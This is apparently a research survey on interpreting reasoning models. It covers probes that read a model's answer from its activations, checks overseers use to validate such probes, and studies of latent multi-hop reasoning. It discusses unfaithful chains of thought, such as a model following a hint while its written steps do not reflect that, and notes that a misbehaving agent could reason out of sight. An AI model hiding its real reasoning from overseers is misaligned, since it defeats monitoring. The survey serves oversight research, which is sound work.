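Much of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty, meaning whether the model can get the answer without writing anything down. Counting digits is easy for a child but hard for a transformer in a single forward pass, whereas R1 can recall a historical term immediately. Kudo and colleagues explain the apparent conflict between their results and those of Cox and colleagues this way, since Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on the one task that required deduction. Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. On the same MMLU questions, the answer could be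 read at the outset from the full R1, but only with close to chance accuracy from a 1.5B model trained to imitate it.

The answer format matters too. When Cox and colleagues converted their probe directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. A vague impression that something is impossible is enough to answer yes or no, but not to produce the exact digit that the arithmetic probes had to predict. On Parity, if the last digit is as likely to change the parity as not, even an almost complete count doesn't help predict the answer, so a probe for the answer should read 0.5 while the model makes steady, correct progress.

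Training can change when a model decides, even on the same task. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to decide immediately, and a probe could then read the decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. When Cox and colleagues tried their method on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly worked on any task. They suspect that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written text. But R1 is also a reasoning model, and its MMLU answers were readable from the start.

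Scalena and colleagues found that difficulty matters less than model family, but this result is harder to compare with the rest because they discarded every response where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. That removed most of the easy cases that drive Boppana and colleagues' contrast. None of these explanations fully accounts for the tool-call decisions either. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read those decisions before the reasoning in two small reasoning models, although some of the prompts may have given the decision away.

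### Using an early answer to judge the reasoning

An early answer that never changes is evidence that the model didn't need the text that followed, but that text could still have mattered. Cox and colleagues' models usually kept their answer when the reasoning was removed, yet often dropped it when the reasoning contained an error. R1's Python answer looked settled at 90% until the model identified which version the question was about. An operator who stopped it at that point would have prevented the correction.

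An overseer who finds an early answer should be reluctant to accept the written reasoning as an account of where the answer came from, but the probe doesn't supply a better one. The model may have recalled the answer, guessed it, worked it out while reading the question, or taken it from the user. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of the last case. Adding a hint raised the share of questions on which a model chose the hinted option from 37% to 95%. With the hint, most of the model's written steps had no notable influence on the outcome. An answer probe would presumably show an early, stable choice here, just as it did when R1 defined "New World Order". To tell the cases apart, an overseer would need a test for the effect of the hint itself, like Mirtaheri and Belkin's.

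A late answer makes the text more credible as a record of the work, as it was in the arithmetic problems. But a probe that stays at chance and then jumps doesn't show what the model was doing before the jump, and the model may have relied on intermediate results it never wrote down. If the probe reads the activations just before the model names an option, the jump may reflect the word the model is about to write rather than a decision, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found on some tasks.

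## Checking what an answer probe is reading

A probe that predicts a model's answer with an AUROC of 0.95 may be reading the answer, or it may be reading the wording of the question, the length of the reasoning so far, or the word the model is about to write. All of these can produce the same test score, so a higher score doesn't distinguish between them. An overseer has to rule out the other explanations one at a time, starting with the labels, because faulty labels affect every later check.

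### Labels from repeated runs

When a model picks tokens partly at random, one run is not enough to label an example. In a 2026 post on nine tasks for testing tools that analyse chains of thought, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues imagine asking a model for a random number from 1 to 100 and having a probe predict whether it will be 50 or lower. From the same point in its reasoning, the model might write 10, 37 or 86, so the label from a single run doesn't show whether a low number was more likely than a high one.

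Suppose the model picks a low number 70% of the time from that point. Even a probe that read this tendency perfectly would match single-run labels only 70% of the time, and an overseer might mistake noise in the labels for error in the probe. With 50 runs, the overseer can estimate the tendency with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065.

Ivanova and colleagues used 50 runs per example to test whether a method could detect that Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. They labeled an example "about to stop" only if the model stopped 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 runs, and "not about to stop" only if it was still reasoning after 200 tokens in at least 45 runs. They discarded all other examples, which made the labels reliable but excluded moments when the model could go either way, and these would also occur in deployment.

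Repeated runs take a lot of compute, so Ivanova and colleagues labelled their training examples from single runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* uses repeated runs only to label the training data, so that compute is needed just once. The trained forecaster then needs only one run.

### Baselines that don't see the activations

The next step is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the same labels. A common choice is a simple classifier that takes TF-IDF scores, which weight each word by how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is in other texts. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations provide information beyond the text.

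In one of Ivanova and colleagues' tasks, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured an option, which was always the correct one. Each method used one chain of thought to classify whether Qwen3-32B had followed the hint or would have chosen that option anyway. The score was the share of hint-following answers correctly identified multiplied by the share of independent answers correctly identified, so guessing would score about 0.25. On questions similar to the training ones, a linear probe scored 0.66 and TF-IDF scored 0.65. GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 by reading the reasoning.

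The text baseline has to be strong. GPT-5.2 did badly at predicting when the model would stop because it classified nearly every chain of thought as about to end. TF-IDF did far better from the same text, so comparing the probes with GPT-5.2 alone would have exaggerated what they gained from the activations. Length was another possible shortcut, since longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end. The researchers removed this shortcut by balancing the two classes within each 500-token band.

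*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify the kind of reasoning operation in a stretch of text. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. However, the text-only classifier was slightly better at identifying when a model was breaking a problem into parts, because the models tend to use stock phrases when they do this.

A text baseline would also help interpret a result by Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked Gemma-2-9B to track nested brackets. A probe recovered the nesting depth with 82% accuracy, although the model got 0% of the answers right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the depth but doesn't use it for its answer. But their probe read activations at the end of written reasoning steps, so it could have picked up a depth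 that was already in the text.

A probe can also rely on shortcuts that are not in the text. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a TF-IDF predictor, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With 135 groups of questions, the 95% interval for the 0.033 difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe and the entropy predictor were statistically indistinguishable. A probe trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct also did about as well. The original probe may have been reading little more than how hard each question was for the model.

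Researchers also overstate a probe's performance if they try every layer and report the best test score. Mendi and Bent avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, such as "verb" for "table", and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined the probe's selectivity as

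selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could memorise far more. An overseer who compared only the scores on the real tags would have no reason to prefer the linear probe.

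*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, although a different test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind selectivity that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe, since the activations can make the task easier or harder. Hewitt and Liang had seen something similar. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but clearly less selective, possibly because the word the model is reading is easier to identify from the first layer.

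The control works because the same words appear in training and testing. When the test questions are new, as in Boppana and colleagues' random-label control, memorising can't help, so shuffled labels test for flaws in the set-up instead. A score that stays above chance after shuffling may come from label frequencies, or from test examples that resemble the training ones too closely. A single shuffle can score high or low by luck, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) refitted its probe on shuffled labels 200 times per model, and none of the refits matched the real result.

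### The next mention or the final answer

When a model weighs several candidate answers in its reasoning, it writes their names. Just before it writes "Boston", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word. If Boston is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer can succeed by detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (November 2026) separated the signal for the final answer from the signal for the next word by looking at places where the next name was not the final answer.

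The researchers used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so the presentation doesn't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles with written reasoning. The researchers found 353 correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one. From each, they took the activation at the token just before the first wrong name. They then trained two small probes of the same design on these activations, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the final answer.

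With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The candidate about to be named is always wrong, so a probe that learned to rule out the right answer would be choosing among the other K − 1. The researchers therefore used the stricter chance level of 1/(K − 1) for predicting the candidate about to be named.

| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
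|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The "emission gap" compares how far each reader rises above chance. For Qwen3.5-4B it is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70.

For Llama it is about 0.58. The gap is not limited to Qwen's last layer, where the model must have its next token ready. From layer 20 of 32 onwards, the reader could recover the next mention more than 90% of the time, while its accuracy on the final answer stayed close to chance.

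An ordinary answer probe would still have looked accurate on these puzzles if the overseer had tested it near the end. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in Qwen's conclusion, the reader recovered it 18% of the time, which is chance level. One token before, it recovered it 86% of the time, as we would expect from a reader that detects the upcoming word.

The researchers found a similar gap, 0.51, on logic puzzles from a public benchmark. But only 61 solutions met the requirement that the model had not yet named the answer, too few for the planned test, so this figure also includes positions after the model had named it.

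### Planting a signal

A final-answer score near chance could mean that the activations contain little about the answer or that the reader is bad at finding it. To test the reader, Han and colleagues added a signal for the correct candidate to each activation and retrained the reader. It recovered the answer 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% with no added signal. If Qwen does store its answer in this form at those positions, the natural signal is probably less than a thirtieth as strong as the added one.

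The model could store the answer in a different form, which this test would miss. A score near chance is also informative only if the test has been shown to detect a signal that is present. On the public logic puzzles, the reader couldn't detect the signal at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the final answer there is much weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

Planting a signal tests only the probe. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which measures what models can report about changes to their own activations, tests its whole procedure by running it on a model trained to make such reports. Finding nothing in that model would show that the procedure is broken.

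### When the final answer is the stronger signal

Han and colleagues also report a contrasting case, in which probes predicted the model's final answer better than the next option it would mention. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with its reasoning mode on and, like Boppana and colleagues, used attention probes that could read everything up to the current token. They tested the probes wherever the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final choice. Over 467 questions, the probe for the next mention beat a baseline that always guesses the most common letter by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63.

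This probe did well even before the model had mentioned any option, so it was not just reading the coming word. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong choice 80% of the time and the correct option 12% of the time, so it does not seem to have been solving the questions itself. The comparison between 63 and 23 is less informative than it looks, though, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next mention keeps changing and is harder to learn.

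The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. The model alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Qwen3.5-4B also showed the stronger signal for the final answer in an exploratory run on MMLU.

The researchers tried to settle this with the attention probe on DecisionDepth, but the probes for the next mention failed to train. With Qwen3-8B, their training loss ended at 1.80 to 1.91, no better than the roughly 1.79 expected from guessing evenly among the candidates. A simpler reader had found the next mention with 97% accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B, so the failure didn't show that the information was absent. Han and colleagues give the same warning, and they didn't calculate the failed probes' accuracy. An overseer can spot this failure by checking the training loss before the test score.

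Another attempt, on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, failed the shuffled-label check. With shuffled labels, the probe still predicted the next option 43% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, because models tend to discuss options in order. The researchers therefore disregarded the gap they had measured on this model.

### Changing the task

A probe that has passed these checks may still depend on something specific to its training task. Ivanova and colleagues trained probes to estimate how undecided Qwen3-32B was partway through its reasoning, measured by the entropy of its forced answers. They scored the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The best probe scored 0.42 on questions like those it was trained on. On four other sets of questions, its median score was −0.88, and every other method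 also fell below zero.

Such a collapse can happen even when the probe is reading the right thing. Average entropy was about 0.03 on one of the new sets and 0.45 on another, so a probe could rank moments correctly and still score them all on the wrong scale. An overseer can test for this by checking the ranking separately, for example with AUROC, and by resetting the alarm threshold using a few examples from the new task.

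Changing the questions can also reveal differences between methods that scored similarly on the original ones. On the task with the professor's hint, TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40 when the questions switched to everyday physical reasoning, while an attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67. There were only 20 new questions, but the result suggests that the probe was using something more general than the words TF-IDF relied on.

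### Intervening on the model

None of the checks so far shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. A common test is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a small example to show why this can mislead. Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y from the second copy. The model fails if later layers read the first copy and is unaffected if they read the second, but y is still in the activations either way.

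In Jiang's experiments on small models, newly trained probes recovered essentially their original accuracy after one direction was deleted. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked unimportant when Jiang removed only one direction.

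A failed intervention needs checking, just as a failed probe does. Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B towards a different final answer just before it wrote the answer. This worked in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from their steering results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could recover perfectly whether a statement was true, yet small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on how often the model told the truth. In one of those tests, the model never told the truth even without a push, so the test could only have detected an increase.

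Successful interventions can also mislead. A toy network like the one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, has three internal values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃. The first value is not connected to the output and the second is always zero, so the network uses only the third. Patching the activation from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives h = (2, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 3, just as it would if the patch had replaced h₃. But the patch changed the output by making h₂ nonzero, which activated a connection that is never active in normal runs. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely would have left the output at 1.

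The same thing can happen in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a single direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP gave −8% on the same measure. Comparing the two results is a useful check, though other researchers have argued that effects through dormant connections can still be meaningful.

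Even an intervention with none of these problems doesn't show how the model reached its answer. We can write the model's computation as g(f(x)), where f turns the prompt x into the activation h, and g turns h into the output. Steering compares g(h + αv) with g(h), so it tests only g, not how f produced h. If one model calculated its answer and another copied it from a hint, but both had the same h and the same later layers, every steering experiment on h would give the same results for both.

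The experiment also measures only the combined effect of everything in g. When Cox and colleagues steered models towards a wrong answer, the steering may have worked through the written reasoning, bypassed it, or directly made the answer's words more likely. They suggest stopping the steering just before the answer to rule out a direct effect on its words, but leave this to future work.

### Reasoning states that rescue a direct answer

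A much larger patching study from November 2026 had impressive results but left the same question open. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer. They replaced the activation at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the activation from each token of the reasoning in turn. They called a reasoning activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

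Linear probes distinguished the two kinds on new questions, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. Activations from early in the reasoning are more likely to be recovering, so a probe could have scored well just by estimating the position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas used a control similar to the random tags for words. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. Probes trained on these labels reached only about 0.55 and 0.53.

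For each question, the researchers then separately averaged the recovering activations (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻). They turned the direct prompt's last activation to point along c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

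With a separate direction for each question, the model was more accurate than with chain of thought and used about a tenth of the tokens. But building each direction requires the correct answer. The researchers tried well over a hundred activations per question and used the answer key to keep the ones that worked. On a yes-or-no question, some could work simply by pushing the model towards "yes". The 85% accuracy therefore isn't achievable on new questions, and it doesn't show that the model had already found the answer. The average direction for a task, which can't contain the answer to a particular question, gave no improvement.

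The patches probably don't all work for the same reason. An earlier study of school maths problems, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still produced the correct answer. So the content of the activation usually matters, but it could be the answer, an intermediate result, or a cue to start calculating. On maths problems, Llama often wrote out short steps such as "$21 + $50 = $71" after the intervention, which fits a cue to calculate better than a stored answer. On logic questions, it replied within about three tokens, and the text doesn't show how it reached its answer.

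The table lists what an overseer can say about an answer probe after each check.

| Check | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Labels from repeated runs | The probe predicts what the model tends to do, not how one run happened to end. |
| Text and uncertainty baselines | The activations gave the probe something that these simpler predictors missed. |
| Shuffled labels and control tasks | Memorising, label frequencies or position do not explain the score. |
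| A second probe for the next mention | The probe is not just reading the word about to appear. |
| Planted signal | If the probe finds nothing, a signal of the planted kind and strength is unlikely to be there. |
| Change of task | The probe works beyond its training task, at least on the tasks tested. |
| Intervention | Changing this part of the activation can change the output. |

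## Looking for the intermediate fact in multi-step questions

Even a well-tested answer probe reports only the answer. To find out how a model got there, researchers have mostly used questions for which they already know the missing step. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" joins two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and John Lennon, whom it never names, is its bridge entity. If r₁ stands for "performer of" and r₂ for "spouse of", the question asks for

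r₂(r₁(Imagine)) = r₂(John Lennon) = Yoko Ono.

A model that replies "Yoko Ono" without a chain of thought may have combined two facts, first identifying Lennon and then his spouse. Or it may have taken a shortcut straight from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono", just as a model could go straight from "legs" and "webs" to 8. To tell which happened, researchers look for the intermediate fact, Lennon, inside the model, or change something and see whether the reply changes.

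### Finding the bridge

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two hops separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using 45,595 prompts and Llama 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens at the end of the description of the singer and measured how strongly it showed the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they swapped the song for "Thriller", which has a different singer. At the best layer, the bridge scored higher with the original description in 71% of cases for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model, where chance is 50%.

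For the second hop, they changed the activation h at that position to

h + α∇R(h),

where R is the lens's score for the bridge, ∇R(h) is the direction in which that score rises fastest, and α is a small step. If the model uses the bridge, strengthening it should bring the reply closer to the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layers, this happened 61–65% of the time, again compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

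Both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts for the 7B model. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, but that baseline is too low. The tests' separate success rates were 71% and 64%, so both would succeed about 45% of the time even if they were unrelated. The result is therefore little evidence that the bridge matters more on prompts where the model finds it. Success rates also varied widely by question type. For questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president, both tests succeeded 66–82% of the time, depending on the model.

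In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove shortcuts before looking for the intermediate fact. They built 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and gave each model two incomplete versions of each question, in this case "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model. The first version was meant to filter out answers given because a person is famous, and the second to filter out answers that rely on a direct link from the song to the spouse.

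The researchers then looked for the bridge with Patchscopes, a method in which a model describes one of its own activations. The method uses a second prompt, which contains a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholder's activation with one from the two-hop question, and the model wrote a description of whatever that activation represented. If the description named John Lennon, they counted the bridge as decoded.

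When the models answered correctly, the researchers could decode the bridge at the end of the first hop in 46–75% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer usually became decodable later, at the last token of the question, as we would expect if the models were combining the two facts in sequence. But the bridge was often just as decodable when a model knew both facts separately and still got the two-hop question wrong. In Llama3-8B, the rate was 46% for both correct and incorrect answers. In Pythia 6.9B, it was 75% for correct answers and 78% for incorrect ones. An overseer who saw "John Lennon" in either model would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer would be right.

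Biran and colleagues suspected that the models sometimes find the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and reran the model from there, so that the activation passed through the layers in between again. This "back-patching" corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

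A failure counted as repaired if back-patching worked with any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some may have worked by luck. Choosing the right pair also requires knowing the answer, so back-patching can't yet improve a model in use. The timing evidence is mixed too. In Llama3-8B, the bridge appeared about three layers later in failures than in successes, as the explanation predicts, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

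### Facts that never appeared together

Damaging the question can't catch every shortcut, because the model may have memorised the answer to the complete question. A stricter test would keep only questions whose subject and answer never occur together in the training text. But searching a whole training corpus for such pairs is very difficult, so even a filtered test may still include some. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that when Yang and colleagues tested for shortcuts in a follow-up to their study, memorised answers could explain much, but not all, of the models' success.

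Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4o, on 693 chains of invented facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") as well as the separate facts, so that the models could learn to combine them. The other 243 chains were for testing.

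The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and could combine them in a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, a failure that some researchers call the two-hop curse. Storing the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones didn't help. Storing facts in the wrong order could not have been the whole problem, since about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck.

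The researchers also rewarded Llama3-8B for making the bridge visible to the logit lens at layer 10. The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with a bridge it had formed reliably. Supervising intermediate states can work in other set-ups. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports accuracy close to that of a written chain of thought on two-hop questions.

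Llama3-8B could still sometimes combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, the model could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, though the model had learned only about 65% of the real facts beforehand. Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence that language models can compose facts internally, because the invented person and Scala's creator had never appeared together.

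### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Researchers have since trained small models from scratch to find out what goes wrong. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of made-up facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. It eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions, but only when the second fact was one that had appeared in those training questions. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted.

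The lower layers represented the bridge correctly even in the failures. When the model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a separate fact, the lower layers can retrieve "Showing" and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive "Hay" and have to retrieve "Showing", which they never learned to do for that fact. When Zhang and colleagues made the model run through the same layers twice, it could use its lower-layer knowledge for the second hop, and the failures largely disappeared. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports a similar explanation. It measured how much models of different sizes can learn, and the results suggest that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it uses a chain of thought.

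Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) describe a simpler remedy in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They added training examples that map each bridge to itself, such as "Hay" to "Hay", and their models could then answer two-hop questions that had never appeared in training. The remedy also worked for a one-layer model that only adds up the contributions of the words in the question, although such a model has no way to do one lookup after another.

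The one-layer model had learned a direct link from subject to answer. Training made "Hay" point to both "Hay" and "Showing", and made "Russ" point to "Hay". Because training favours solutions in which related words share structure, "Russ" came to point to "Showing" as well. The direct link worked almost perfectly when each subject had one kind of first-hop fact, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of kinds rose to nine. A standard GPT-2 model's accuracy fell in much the same way, and Lin and colleagues found signs of similar direct links in larger language models after fine-tuning.

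This weakens Balesni and colleagues' claim to have ruled out shortcuts. Keeping two facts in separate documents prevents a model from memorising an answer that somebody has written down, but training may still link the subject directly to the answer. The 20% could therefore include some of these shortcuts.

### What has changed since

More capable models are much better at two-hop questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that combine unrelated real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. The models had to answer immediately. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

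| Model | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Meaningless filler text after the question raised the reported scores for Opus 4 and Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve long maths problems without written working suggests that the newest models can do more.

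Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8B parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, then three statements linking people born in the same year, then a question that required combining a birth year with one of those statements. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. By contrast, when Greenblatt put lookup tables in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three lookups perfectly and got chains of four right more than 75% of the time. Combining facts from the prompt may matter more for oversight than answering trivia questions does because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a misbehaving agent may find most of the relevant facts in its context.

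### Replacing the bridge

The best-known evidence that a large model uses an intermediate fact comes from Lindsey and colleagues. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their attribution graph included features for "Texas", which the prompt doesn't mention. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model can use its representation of the state to choose a capital. The graph also contained a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas, so both the two-step route and a shortcut contributed to the answer.

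A swap like this could mislead if the replacement also carried the new answer, for example if the California features also encoded "Sacramento". *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a test that makes this explanation less likely. Gemma-2-27B read a list such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and had to continue it with the capital of the last city's country, Ottawa. The researchers then patched in the output that a small group of attention heads had produced on a different list, which paired universities with their countries' telephone codes.

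If the donor prompt ended with a Swiss university, its own answer was Switzerland's telephone code, but after the patch the model tended towards Bern, which was the right answer to neither prompt. Across many such pairs, the donor country's capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time, although it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the patch. This is hard to explain unless the heads carried something like the country itself. The 2B version of Gemma had a much weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism.

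### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model works through a question one hop at a time, the bridge should appear before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists every intermediate fact. The questions had up to four hops, and so up to three bridges. The researchers tested GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B, and kept only the questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each separate fact. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which they could decode each entity, both at the last token of the subject (such as "Imagine") and at the last token of the question.

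The table shows the averages for Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. The last column counts individual questions where the answer appeared strictly before the first bridge, out of those where the researchers could decode both.

| Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the last token | Answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.61 | Layer 10.11 | 37% of 258 |
| Three | Layer 4.08 | Layer 4.64 | 46% of 185 |
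| Four | Layer 5.61 | Layer 4.24 | 70% of 116 |

On average, two-hop questions show the expected order, which may explain why earlier studies found it, but more than a third of individual two-hop questions show the reverse. With four hops, the average order is reversed. The last token can only collect information that earlier positions already hold, so an answer present at the last token at layer 4 can't depend on something the subject token first represents at layer 5 or 6.

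Liu and colleagues explain this with what they call a recall-and-extract account. In the early layers, MLPs recall many facts that the words so far make likely, without working through the hops in order. By the last token, the model has seen the whole question, and this context can bring up the final answer before every bridge is decodable. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts whatever is relevant. The researchers treat the final prediction as a sum over routes:

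P(answer) ≈ P(step-by-step route) × P(answer given that route) + P(direct route) × P(answer given that route) + other routes.

On this account, the progression from bridge to answer is only the most likely route, and a shortcut is a case where direct recall decides the answer. Back-patching, which copies a deep activation into an early layer, may then work because it strengthens recall of the answer, not because it gives the model time for the second hop. The repair rates fit both explanations.

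To find out whether the model uses this early answer, Liu and colleagues ran each question again with noise added to the subject, then copied one activation at a time from the noisy run into a normal one. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer, P_normal − P_patched. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers lowered it more at the last few tokens than at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama, disturbing the last tokens lowered it much less than disturbing the subject.

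These results don't fit together as neatly as the account suggests. Llama's average order reversed, but its early activations at the last token had comparatively little effect on the answer. GPT-J depended more on those activations, yet its average order never reversed. On four-hop questions, GPT-J's first bridge appeared at layer 5.37 on average and its answer at 9.47, though these averages cover only 42 questions. Llama may therefore recall the answer early without mainly relying on that recall to answer.

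Another reason for caution is that Patchscopes can produce near-random text at shallow layers. This text often includes common names, such as countries and cities, which may match the answer by chance. The researchers recorded the first match over repeated attempts, so one chance match can make an entity seem to appear too early. They therefore discarded the 90% of outputs that were least similar to the question. With this filter applied across the whole dataset, Llama's answer on four-hop questions still came first, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. At the subject token, the same filter moved the average for the answer from layer 4.64 to layer 10.26. Because the estimates are so unstable, the order of two averages is more informative than the exact layers, and a gap of 0.17 layers is weak evidence even of the order.

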